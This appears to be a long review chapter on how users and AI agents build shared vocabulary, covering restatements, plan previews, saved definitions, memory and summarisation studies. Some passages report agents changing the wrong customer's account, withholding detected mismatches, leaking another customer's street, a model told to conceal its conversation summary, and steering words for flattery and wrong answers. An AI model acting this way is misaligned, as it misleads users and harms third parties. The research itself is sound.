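The study was small, and most participants were working on a task the researchers had given them, so they had little reason to hold firm views in advance. People who sort their own reports may have firmer views. But the professional content moderators whom Wang and colleagues interviewed for *Agile Deliberation* defined such concepts as part of their job, and they too refined their definitions by looking for borderline images.

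The participant with the hashtags had run into a question they hadn't considered, and raising such questions is a good use of a probe example. Two others first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then, after seeing the model's output, required this of only most names. They may have realised that the first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to fit the model. The second possibility is more worrying, because the agent would seem to understand the user better when it was the user who had adapted.

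Li and colleagues looked for this kind of influence and didn't find it. People who had talked to GPT-4 gave about the same share of yes answers to each test case as people who had only written a description. This suggests that GPT-4 didn't push answers in one direction overall, but individuals could have changed their minds in opposite directions without affecting the averages.

*Agile Deliberation* treats changes to a definition as part of the process. The system first suggests subcategories, such as fresh fruit for "healthy food", and the user accepts or rejects them. It then shows small groups of images, each about one unclear case, such as salads with creamy dressing. The user judges the images and can explain why, and a language model rewrites the definition to match.

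Nine people without experience as professional moderators each used this system on one concept and searched for borderline images themselves on another. With the system, classifiers scored 10 or 11 points higher on F1 than ones that used only the initial description. With manual searching, they gained 8 points on one concept and lost 3 on the other. The comparison on the latter concept is weak because the manual group started at 0.82 and the system group at 0.48, which left the system group much more room to improve. The participants' comments are more informative than the scores. One participant found it hard to search for borderline cases because "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions".

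If meanings can change during the conversation, the agent has to be careful with earlier answers. *Agile Deliberation* picks the definition that best fits the user's judgements from every round, including early ones that the user might no longer agree with. Several people in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted to go back and change their grades, and were glad that they could. Another twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. So an agent can't assume that a user who answers consistently has settled on a meaning, or that one who contradicts an earlier answer has made a mistake. When a new answer about "old" conflicts with an earlier one, the agent should show the user both reports and ask which answer still holds.

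## Restatements: agents saying how they understood a request

When an agent restates a request, it commits to one reading and leaves the user to object. For "archive the old reports", a restatement can take several forms:

| Form | What the agent might write |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "You want me to archive every report that a newer version has replaced." |
| List of assumptions | "I'm assuming that drafts count as reports and that you want me to include subfolders." |
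| Plan preview | "I'll compare version numbers, move the replaced files and send you a list." |
| Translation of the agent's code or plan | "Move each file whose name also appears with a higher version number." |

A translation turns what the agent has already written back into ordinary language. In the other forms, the agent usually describes what it intends to do, which may not match what it then does.

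Restatements have a big advantage over clarifying questions because they let users correct a misunderstanding even when the agent was certain it had understood. Questions can only settle doubts the agent already has.

### Why repeating the user's word proves little

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, list five ways a listener can show that they have understood, roughly from weakest to strongest:

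1. They keep paying attention.
2. They start a relevant next turn, such as an answer.
3. They nod or say "uh huh".
4. They demonstrate what they understood, for example by paraphrasing it.
5. They repeat the speaker's words exactly.

The top rank for exact repetition makes more sense in light of one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, a library call in which one person reads out a book number, "F six two", and the other repeats it. Understanding a book number is almost entirely a matter of hearing it correctly. Clark and Schaefer note that a repetition shows what the listener heard, while a paraphrase shows what the listener understood.

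An agent rarely misreads the words of a typed request, so repeating them, as in "I will archive the old reports", does little to show that it understood what they meant. In one conversation, a speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, meaning "who decides what price it'll go on the market", and the partner names the building society's surveyor. This answer exposes the misunderstanding, which repeating the word "evaluates" would have hidden.

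Suppose a user asks an agent to archive old reports, meaning those replaced by newer versions, but the agent takes "old" to mean more than a year old. Each meaning covers 14 reports, and 12 of them are the same. "I will archive 14 old reports" doesn't reveal the mistake, because the number is right under both meanings. A list of the 14 file names contains two wrong ones, but a user who checks three names at random has about a 60% chance of missing both. "I will archive the 14 reports that are more than a year old" reveals the mistake, provided the user reads it.

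Giving the file names as well as the rule still helps, because the rule may contain another vague word, such as "outdated" in "the outdated reports", and the names show how the agent applied it. If the agent knows which files fit one reading but not another, it can put those first: "This includes the budget from two years ago, which has no newer version."

The user's reply is usually weaker evidence than the restatement. According to Clark and Schaefer, people expect each acceptance to need less evidence than the one before, which is why conversations don't turn into endless confirmations of confirmations. One speaker said "F six two", the other said "yes", and they moved on. But a user who types "yes" without reading the restatement looks the same as one who has checked it, and a fluent paraphrase may leave people feeling understood when they haven't been.

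### Translating code back into words the user can reuse

A restatement can also teach users which words an agent handles well. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built a spreadsheet tool to do this. The user typed a request, and Codex (an early code-writing model from OpenAI, not today's coding agent of the same name) turned it into Python. The tool ran the code and showed the result, but not the code. It then translated the code into numbered steps in plain English, which the user could edit and submit as a new request.

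In their main example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks the tool to "calculate average mission length". Some cells come back empty. The steps show that the tool divided each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appeared in their list of missions. Some astronauts had no mission with "STS" in its name, so the tool divided by zero. The journalist edits that step to count the commas in the list and add one, then runs it again.

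The tool translated the code using fixed rules for analysing it, so every phrase corresponded to something the code did. The steps also had to work as commands, which sometimes made them harder to read. "String" worked very well with Codex but meant nothing to most users, so the researchers tested "text" and found that it worked too. When they fed the recommended steps back into Codex, the new code gave the same output as the original about 85% of the time.

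Twenty-four people tried three tasks. Half had the translated steps, and the other half had a version with general advice, such as splitting the task into steps and saying what type of result they expected.

| | Translated steps | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed all three tasks | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time for all three | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Average requests before a solution, by task | 3.2, 3.5, 4.5 | 2.3, 3.3, 2.4 |
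| Times people built on a partial answer | 19 | 7 |
| Times people started over | 8 | 12 |

The differences in time, number of requests, mental effort and ease of use were not statistically significant, but people recovered from failures differently. The first task was to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the tool sometimes counted games played there instead. People could not see this mistake from the number alone, but the steps included the "Host City" column. One participant said they saw the problem immediately and redirected the tool to the "Winner" column.

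Seven of the 12 people given translated steps picked up the tool's vocabulary and phrasing, such as "select rows where". One person with little programming experience described learning "what it wants me to say". Four saw the steps as useful documentation for themselves or colleagues.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the translations improved people's understanding of what the tool could do and how to talk to it. Their evidence is mainly what participants said and how they reworded their requests, and nobody tested what participants had learned. The sessions lasted about 65 minutes, so they couldn't show whether the new vocabulary saved time later. More than half of the participants were moderately or highly experienced programmers, who may find phrases like "select rows where" easier to adopt than most people would.

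Users also adapted to the tool's words without the tool learning anything about theirs. Current models can interpret many more phrasings than Codex could, so finding the right command probably matters less now. However, a model can still use the wrong column even if it can interpret almost any phrasing.

### Plan previews

Many agents now show a plan before they start. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that waits for the user to accept its plan, which the user can edit directly or change by typing a message. Its designers hypothesise that this reveals a lack of common ground early and saves effort later. The user approves a description of the plan, which differs from the agent's internal version.

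*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people check such plans. In a simulation, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Three tasks started with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. Some participants could edit the plans, while others had to accept them.

Depending on the plan, between 79% and 97% of participants who couldn't edit the plans said they trusted a flawed one to give a correct outcome. Experts had rated these plans as flawed, but one of them, for a credit card payment, led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so it was reasonable to trust it.

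The currency exchange task is a clearer failure. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. At least 80% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it, and none of them got the right result. Even among people who could edit it, only 10–13% got the right result. The plan restated the request correctly, but the agent went wrong when turning it into actions, and a reader could predict that only by remembering a rule from the tutorial.

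Editing also damaged good plans. The three correct plans started at 5 on a five-point quality scale and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. For setting an alarm, success fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and the agent then ran it automatically. Taking part in planning was also more mentally demanding and frustrating.

A correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct result either. The plan for a trip to Japan was right, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 3–6% when the agent ran automatically and 22–23% when people checked each step. A current agent would presumably make fewer mistakes in both planning and execution. Users might then check its plans less carefully, because most would contain no mistakes.

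How users correct a plan also matters. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people from a research lab used a tool that showed the plan as a diagram. They could change steps directly or type feedback about all or part of the plan, and they mixed the two methods. If a user deletes a step directly, the tool removes it, but a model has to interpret a typed correction and may misunderstand that too. Feedback on a selected part leaves the other steps unchanged, so the user doesn't have to check the whole plan again.

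In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues suggest that agents get permission for steps that are expensive, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences, and perhaps go ahead with the rest. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent clears out files nobody has opened for a while and deletes project documents the user had meant to review. In another, an agent reports every small change to a user's social media schedule, so the user overlooks the one update that matters and a post goes out during a sensitive industry event. They also suggest focusing on steps that would surprise the user, although the agent has to guess which ones those are.

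### Stating an assumption or stopping to ask

An agent unsure what a user means by "old" can ask and wait, or it can say "I'm taking 'old' to mean replaced by a newer version" and carry on. Asking makes the user stop and answer, even when the agent's guess was right. Stating the assumption takes little effort from the user when the guess was right, but if it was wrong, the user has to spot the error and undo the work.

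In the earlier "old reports" example, the agent is 70% sure of its reading. Archiving the right files is worth 10, asking subtracts 5, and an uncorrected mistake is worth −20, or −1 if the user can easily restore the files. To extend the example to stated assumptions, suppose that reading one subtracts 1 from the user's payoff, and that undoing and redoing the work subtracts 3.

| | Archive deletes files at once | Archive deletes files after thirty days | User can restore files at any time |
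|---|---|---|---|
| Act without saying anything | 1 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Ask first | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| State the assumption and act; user catches 3 in 4 errors | 0 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| State the assumption and act; user catches half of errors | 0 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

If the files are lost for good as soon as the agent acts, stating the assumption while acting is useless, and the agent should ask first. If the files are always easy to restore, it should state the assumption and act. In the middle column, stating the assumption beats asking only if the user would catch a wrong one more than about 62% of the time. The currency exchange plan suggests that people can catch wrong assumptions much less often than that, at least when the error is hard to see.

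In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar standard. Before an agent acts, each claim the action depends on should have been checked by the agent or settled by the user. Otherwise, the agent has to tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

Agents don't reliably tell the user about a problem when they act. In one test, Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents an action they could reverse, in cases where a search showed one matching record but reported two. Being able to undo the action made agents that had held back before more likely to act, but no more likely to tell the user about the mismatch. Of the 12 agents that acted, 11 mentioned it in at most half of the runs where they acted.

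### When a name fits two records

The rest of that study covers requests where the user means one thing and the agent finds another that fits the same description. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the system contains two people with that name. The researchers varied what the search returned and counted how often agents went ahead without asking.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest three models |
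|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One match and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, looked up the second reservation whenever the search mentioned it. When nothing pointed to it, they had no reason to look, and they couldn't have learned whether a second reservation existed by being more cautious about the one record they could see.

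The same problem can make a restatement misleading. In a simulated online shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one making the request. One agent wrote "I found your account, Yara", then cancelled an order belonging to the other Yara. The customer could not tell from that sentence that anything was wrong. When the search returned the other customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newer models tested there did so in about a fifth.

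More detail would have exposed the mix-up, but it would also have revealed another customer's information. When the search showed both accounts with partly hidden addresses, agents changed the wrong account in only about 1% of conversations. However, they often read out both addresses so the customer could choose, and they revealed the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this was possible.

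A question worked better here. The researchers made the search require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. No agent could change the wrong account as long as the customer answered truthfully, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did with only one customer of that name. But the question has to distinguish the two accounts. The two newer models made 14 changes after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of these followed an answer that couldn't distinguish the accounts, and none followed one that could.

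Users can state their assumptions too, which gives agents something to check. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete a folder and added "It is empty", although the search counted one file in it. Across tasks like this, 27 earlier agents went ahead in 28% of runs when the user made the false claim and 67% when the user didn't. But adding "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" raised the rate from 65% to 78% among the 18 agents in that comparison. The agents seem to have checked claims about the record they were looking at and trusted claims about anything else.

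These tests are about which record a description refers to, so they don't show how agents handle a word with two senses, such as "old".

### Reports in words the user has never seen

Users also have to understand what agents report back. While working, agents name their files, test runs and findings, and these names can end up in messages to users who have never seen them. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 480 replies. The replies came from eight models that each worked on four research and business projects for a scripted requester.

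A separate model then read each reply in the requester's place. It was given only the requester's messages and files and the agent's earlier replies. It listed the questions a requester would need answered to follow the reply, then looked for a passage that answered each one. A reply failed if it left any of these questions unanswered, was in the wrong language, or didn't address the request.

By this measure, 54% of the replies failed. The failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Of the failed replies, 46% referred to material the requester hadn't seen, and 42% used labels the agent had made up. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 compared its results with "R07" and "R09", the reference numbers of two papers in a database that only the agent had searched. The failure rate was highest, at 70%, when the agent had used tools in three or more turns before replying.

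The test is strict, since a reply fails if it contains even one unexplained name, but human readers were strict too. In a check with five of them, a majority failed 71% of the replies in which the model had found exactly one gap, and 26% of those in which it had found none. A real requester could also ask what "R07" means, which the script didn't allow for, so in many cases an unusable reply may lead to just one more question.

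Jiang and colleagues tried several remedies at 256 points in these projects:

| Remedy | Replies that failed | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 1.41 |
| Telling the agent what the requester has seen | 50% | 1.34 |
| Telling the agent what the reply must contain | 43% | 1.07 |
| Having a second model rewrite the reply | 36% | 1.13 |

Just reminding agents that the requester hadn't seen their work made no significant difference. The more effective instruction included this reminder and added concrete requirements, such as answering the latest message first and defining every name the requester hadn't seen. The second model had the same requirements and the full record of the work, so it could replace a label with what it stood for. Human readers who didn't know which version they were judging also failed fewer of the rewritten replies, 32% compared with 52%.

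None of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed replies contained a made-up label, so agents can do this kind of work without passing their private names on to the user. Where such labels did appear, about 23% came from notes the agent had written in an earlier session and reloaded as memory, so an agent can keep using a name for weeks that the user has never learned.

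## Definitions and new words that last beyond one request

The notes that keep an agent's private labels alive between sessions can also hold definitions from the user. If the user says in May that "old" means "replaced by a newer version", the agent shouldn't need to ask again in June. But an answer becomes part of a shared vocabulary only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | What goes wrong with "old" otherwise |
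|---|---|
| The agent stores the meaning | In June, the agent asks again or guesses. |
| The agent can apply it to new cases | The agent knows which reports were old in May but can't judge June's. |
| Both sides can rely on it | The user can't tell whether the agent still uses the agreed meaning. |
| Both sides can revise it | The agent keeps the May meaning after the user has changed it. |

A definition such as "replaced by a newer version" is more useful than a list of the reports the user approved in May, because the agent can check any report against it. The list would last until June but wouldn't help with June's reports.

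The user and the agent can rely on a definition saved in the agent's memory only if the user remembers it and the agent's system loads it. If the user has forgotten the May conversation, they will keep spelling out what they mean. If they remember it but the system didn't load the note, they will say "old" and wrongly expect the agent to know what they mean. The user needs a way to see which definitions the agent is using.

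Suppose that in July the user asks the agent to archive "the old contracts", meaning the expired ones. Under the May definition, the agent would leave an expired contract in place if nothing had replaced it. The user gave that definition for reports, where it is still correct, so the note should record what it applies to.

The case is harder in August, when the user says "archive the old reports, like the 2024 budget", but that budget is still the latest version. The user may have changed the definition, made an exception, or wrongly assumed that a newer budget exists. The agent should ask which it is, because the answer determines how to change the note, if at all.

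A colleague who shares the folder never agreed to the May definition of "old". If the agent applies it to the colleague's request, it treats a pact with one user as a convention that everyone shares. It would be safer to store the definition under the user's name and check it with the colleague: "I've been using 'old' for reports that a newer version has replaced. Do you mean that too?"

### Systems that learned language from their users

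Researchers ran into most of these problems before large language models existed. Wang, Liang and Manning (2016), in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, built a game in which the computer started with no language. The player had to turn one arrangement of coloured blocks into another, but only the computer could move blocks. The player typed a command in any language, the computer listed possible results, and the player picked the correct one. The computer learned from each choice.

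Each of the 100 players taught the computer from scratch. Most used English, one used Polish, and five invented their own language. The best players used short, consistent commands and avoided synonyms. Many adapted to the computer over time, for example by shortening "Remove the red ones" to "Remove red". But 22 players taught it no real language and finished mostly by scrolling.

At first, a computer that had learned "remove red" would also remove red blocks when the player typed "remove cyan". The researchers then had it take into account that a player who wanted red blocks removed would probably have typed "remove red" again. For the ten best players, this raised the share of commands it got right on the first try from 48.6% to 52.8%. Across all players, the share rose only from 33.3% to 33.8%, because the reasoning works only if players use words consistently.

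The computer could also get the right result while misinterpreting the player's words. If a player used "pos 1" and "pos 4" for the two ends of the row, the computer could take "pos" to mean "rightmost" and "pos 1" to mean "leftmost". The player saw only the results, so they wouldn't notice the misunderstanding until they needed a block in the middle.

*Instructable Intelligent Personal Agent* (Azaria, Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2016) describes LIA, an email assistant that let people define commands in words. LIA started with basic instructions, such as setting a recipient. When it didn't understand a command, it offered to learn it and asked for the steps one at a time. One user taught it that "go" meant moving to the next email and reading it.

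LIA could apply a taught command to new cases. After a user taught it "forward to Charlie", it detected that Charlie appeared in both the command and the steps. It replaced the name with a blank, so it could then forward emails to any contact.

Of 123 people who tried LIA, only 50 finished all the tasks. Of those 50, 46 taught it commands and reused them, although no task required it. Azaria and colleagues estimate that teaching saved the 50 people about 12 minutes each, or 39.4% of their time. They seem to have divided the saving by the time people actually took. As a share of the time the tasks would have taken without teaching, the saving is closer to 28%. They also assumed that each command people avoided giving would have taken 14 seconds, and they had no comparison group of people who couldn't teach LIA.

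The problem of the colleague came up here too. Azaria and colleagues wanted a community of users to teach LIA together, but left open which commands everyone should get and which should stay with one user, since some might be personal, confusing or even malicious. In *LIA*, Labutov, Srivastava and Mitchell later described a version that could also learn conditional procedures.

### How one definition becomes a general rule

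Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017), in *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, had a whole community teach one system. In their program, Voxelurn, people built structures out of coloured cubes. They started with a small programming language, which included commands such as "add red top", and extended it as follows:

1. The user types a phrase. If the system can interpret it, it shows the possible results and the user picks one.
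2. If it can't, or if the user rejects every result, it asks for a definition.
3. The user defines the phrase with commands the system already understands. If the definition contains another new phrase, the user defines that as well.
4. The system compares the phrase with its definition and turns matching parts into blanks.

For example, a user might define "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]". The colour, direction and number appear on both sides, so the system learns the pattern "add [colour] [direction] times [number]". It can then carry out "add blue left times 5" without another definition. It also learns the broader pattern "[action] times [number]", which works for actions other than adding blocks.

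Choosing the blanks is the difficult part. Suppose a user defines "add red left and here" as "add red left; add red". If the system makes all of "add red left" a blank, then "add blue left and here" puts a blue block on the left and a red one here. The right rule has separate blanks for the colour and the direction. The system picks the blanks that score best under what it has learned so far, and gives less weight to rules that often generalise badly.

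Users could build definitions on top of one another. "Add palm tree" depended on "brown trunk height 3", which depended on "add brown top 3 times", which depended on the original programming language.

Over three days, 42 people built 230 structures in Voxelurn. Language that users had taught the system accounted for 72.9% of all the commands they accepted and 85.9% of the last 10,000. These figures include abbreviations such as "l" for "select left", so they partly reflect people wanting to type less. The researchers also paid bonuses to people whose definitions others reused, and everyone had first passed a test that required the original language. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can build on each other's definitions, but weaker evidence that they would do so without a reward.

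Wang and colleagues found that when users sharing a language could redefine its original commands, "red" could come to mean many different colours, and the confusion spread to other phrases. They therefore stopped users from redefining those commands. For phrases that users taught it, the system learned whose definitions each user tended to accept. A similar arrangement could work for "old", with one shared store of definitions and a record of who uses which.

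Every definition in Voxelurn eventually led back to commands with exact effects, an advantage that current agents lack. *ANPL* (2023) criticises this approach for restricting users to a specialised language. With current agents, users can define "old" in any words, including vague ones.

### Where present agents keep definitions

Current AI agents can keep a definition in the conversation, in saved memory or in a project instruction file, a text file that a coding agent loads when it starts work.

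| Place | How long the definition lasts | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Until the session ends or a summary drops it | The user |
| Saved memory | Across sessions, whenever the system loads it | The user, if the product shows it |
| Project instruction file | Until someone edits the file | Everyone on the project |

The prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) include the 20 saved memories most similar to the user's request, along with the user's custom instructions. A saved definition of "old" would probably be included for "archive the old reports", but it might not be for "tidy up the finance folder", even though the agent may have to decide which reports are old there too.

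*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model was given a summary of past conversations and told not to mention that it had one. This may make personalised replies feel more natural, but it leaves the user unable to tell whether an agreed definition still applies.

A definition stored in a project file is easier to inspect, but it applies to everyone on the project, including colleagues who never agreed to it.

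### Whether agents follow the definitions they have

Leading models nearly always follow a definition given in the question. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested models on 1,244 questions that gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%.

Problems arise when the definition is missing. Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then tested models on them without providing the definitions.

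| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong answers | GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

"Old" meaning "replaced by a newer version" is a common word with a new meaning, so it belongs to the riskiest group. An agent that has lost the definition will probably assume "old" refers to age, and it may not notice that anything is missing. When the researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Flash the questions ten more times, it repeated the same wrong answer every time in 93 of 229 cases. For common words with new meanings, its stated confidence identified its errors no better than chance.

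A user could lower this risk by choosing a less familiar label, such as "superseded", but models can handle unfamiliar words poorly. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which replacing one word with a new near-synonym almost halved the quality of machine translation. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) found that five models could define only 13–30% of Korean words from the year their training data ended, but could infer a meaning from a single example of use. So a new label may work well if the agent also sees the definition or an example.

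An agent that has lost a definition shouldn't write a replacement from general knowledge. When DeepSeek V4 Flash did this, its accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%, because it corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. With the original definition, it reached 96.6%.

Definitions helped less with real contracts. One contract used "Trademarks" only for the names in an attached list, and another clause required the distributor to report misuse of "the Trademarks". Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra gave the wrong answer when asked whether this clause covered a similar name that wasn't on the list. Across 1,500 contract questions, adding definitions fixed 163 of the model's 320 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some definitions depended on other parts of the contract that the model wasn't given.

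The contract figures are rough because a model wrote both the questions and the answers. When two other models checked 20 of the questions, both agreed with the stored answer on only 13. Still, Wu and Xiao's advice to store a definition with its source and scope seems sound. For "old", the note could include who defined the word, when they defined it, and that the definition applies to reports.

Agents follow project files less reliably. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from such files against changes that coding agents had made to real projects. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed some instructions every time and others never. Part of this split may be due to small samples, since an instruction that applied to only one change must score either 0% or 100%. The study covered instructions of all kinds, so it is only indirect evidence about definitions.

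*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reviews earlier studies that suggest what might help definitions last. In one study, agents opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder, so a definition belongs in the file that the agent always loads. In another, converting project rules into automatic checks outside the model raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. A script could check that a newer version of a report exists before the agent archives it, but it couldn't check whether a report is "outdated". Changing the file's structure made no detectable difference in 1,650 sessions.

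Agents can also follow a file too closely. In a study described in the same review, Xu and Wu found that two coding agents obeyed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices. With one added sentence, the share of choices that matched the project's actual code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. If the user changes what "old" means but nobody edits the file, the agent may well keep using the May definition.

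### What summaries leave out

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software usually has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. It has become routine, and *Slipstream* (2026) notes that agent systems often trigger it well before the limit.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined what summaries kept in 44 real coding sessions. Of 269 requirements that users had stated, 81% survived the next summary. The losses were very uneven:

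| What the user had specified | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but a rule about how to work may exist only in the conversation. A definition of "old" is like such a rule because it determines which files the agent moves. If the definition had a 64% chance of surviving each summary of the conversation, it would survive three in a row only about a quarter of the time. The real odds may be better, since a model that keeps a definition once may be more likely to keep it again.

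Language models also judged the results in this study, and a second judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. An earlier test cited by Salle and colleagues found that only about 17% of side instructions, such as not deleting emails until the user confirms, survived. That test mostly used open models that could hold less text, and it cut the sessions off artificially.

In a separate experiment, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The summarising prompt included an instruction to list lasting constraints, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Part of this increase may come from differences between models, because the later averages include only runs that needed many summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

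Summaries can also change what a request means. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary records only that the next step is to send the list, so the agent sends every title it found, including ones the friend didn't ask for. The researchers surveyed 29 summarising prompts and found that most call for decisions and next steps, so a definition, which is neither, may easily get lost.

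The simplest precaution is to write the definition to a file that the software reloads after each summary. Just saving the whole conversation to disk may not be enough, because the agent would have to realise something was missing before searching for it. Salle and colleagues found that saving the conversation didn't improve task scores, although such scores are a poor measure of whether agents recovered lost rules.

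### Words for concepts that models have and people lack

With "old", the user has a meaning and the agent has to learn it. A model may also have useful concepts for which people have no word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models need new words, or neologisms, to close this gap. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

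1. People and models divide up the world differently.
2. Familiar words hide the differences. For example, researchers found a unit in one model that roughly tracked whether a text was positive, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name makes it easy to assume that the model's concept matches the human one.
3. A complete account of a model's calculations is too detailed to use in conversation, and general remarks about its behaviour are too vague.
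4. A new word can pick out a concept at a useful level of detail, and people can combine it with ordinary language.

In their best example, researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn a machine's concepts, but not that they need new words to do so.

One objection is that new words are unnecessary if the description in existing words is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but compare it to having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". That is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their title.

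Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. They reply that models with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap between their concepts and ours, because people don't yet know how to do what those models do. They answer those who would rather map every circuit in a model by pointing out that scientists have mapped the whole nervous system of a small worm and still don't meaningfully understand it.

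A model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word with its own embedding and use it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". They then adjust only that embedding until the model gives the kind of answer they want. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't include the new word.

In one test, researchers trained a new word to mean what Google's Gemma model itself considers good. Gemma scored its own answers, and the word was trained on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When prompts used the new word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". The gap is small, and the test didn't include the ordinary word "good", which might have worked as well.

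In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a small Gemma model. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. They also asked the model what the word meant, then replaced the word with the model's explanation to see whether the explanation had the same effect. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

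| Concept | New word | Model's explanation | Best one-word synonym from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked very well for everything except long answers. But the explanations did at least as well on four of the seven concepts and almost as well on flattery, which supports the objection that ordinary language is often enough. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote each explanation by condensing Gemma's answers to a dozen questions. All seven concepts were human ones that already have names, so these results are weak evidence about concepts that only models have.

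The closest test of a machine concept used a new word for answers that a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when it saw five examples instead. However, 63% of its answers for this word were also short, so the word may partly have meant "short". When the researchers asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, Gemma's success rate on the "likely" requirement fell to 24%.

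Some of the synonyms made sense only to models. For the new word that Gemma had been trained to associate with one-sentence answers, Gemma's output included the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. An English word can therefore have a meaning that is stable across two models but that few users would guess.

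These new words aren't yet a shared language. The model can respond to them, but Hewitt and colleagues don't let it produce them, so it can't use a new word to tell a person something. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated agents can invent and agree on words among themselves, but no people took part in the experiments. Training a new embedding also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial agents don't normally have. For a word like "old", a definition in a project file is much easier to change than an embedding, and the colleague can read it too.

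## Whether people and models settle on the same expressions

Researchers usually use a repeated reference game to study how partners arrive at a shared expression. A director describes the same items to a matcher round after round, as in the tangram experiment. In recent studies, a language model that can process images takes one or both roles.

Three measures track a pair's progress: the share of items the matcher identifies (accuracy), the number of words in a description (length), and how much a description reuses words from the pair's previous description of the same item (word overlap). As people form pacts, accuracy normally rises, length falls, and overlap rises or stays high.

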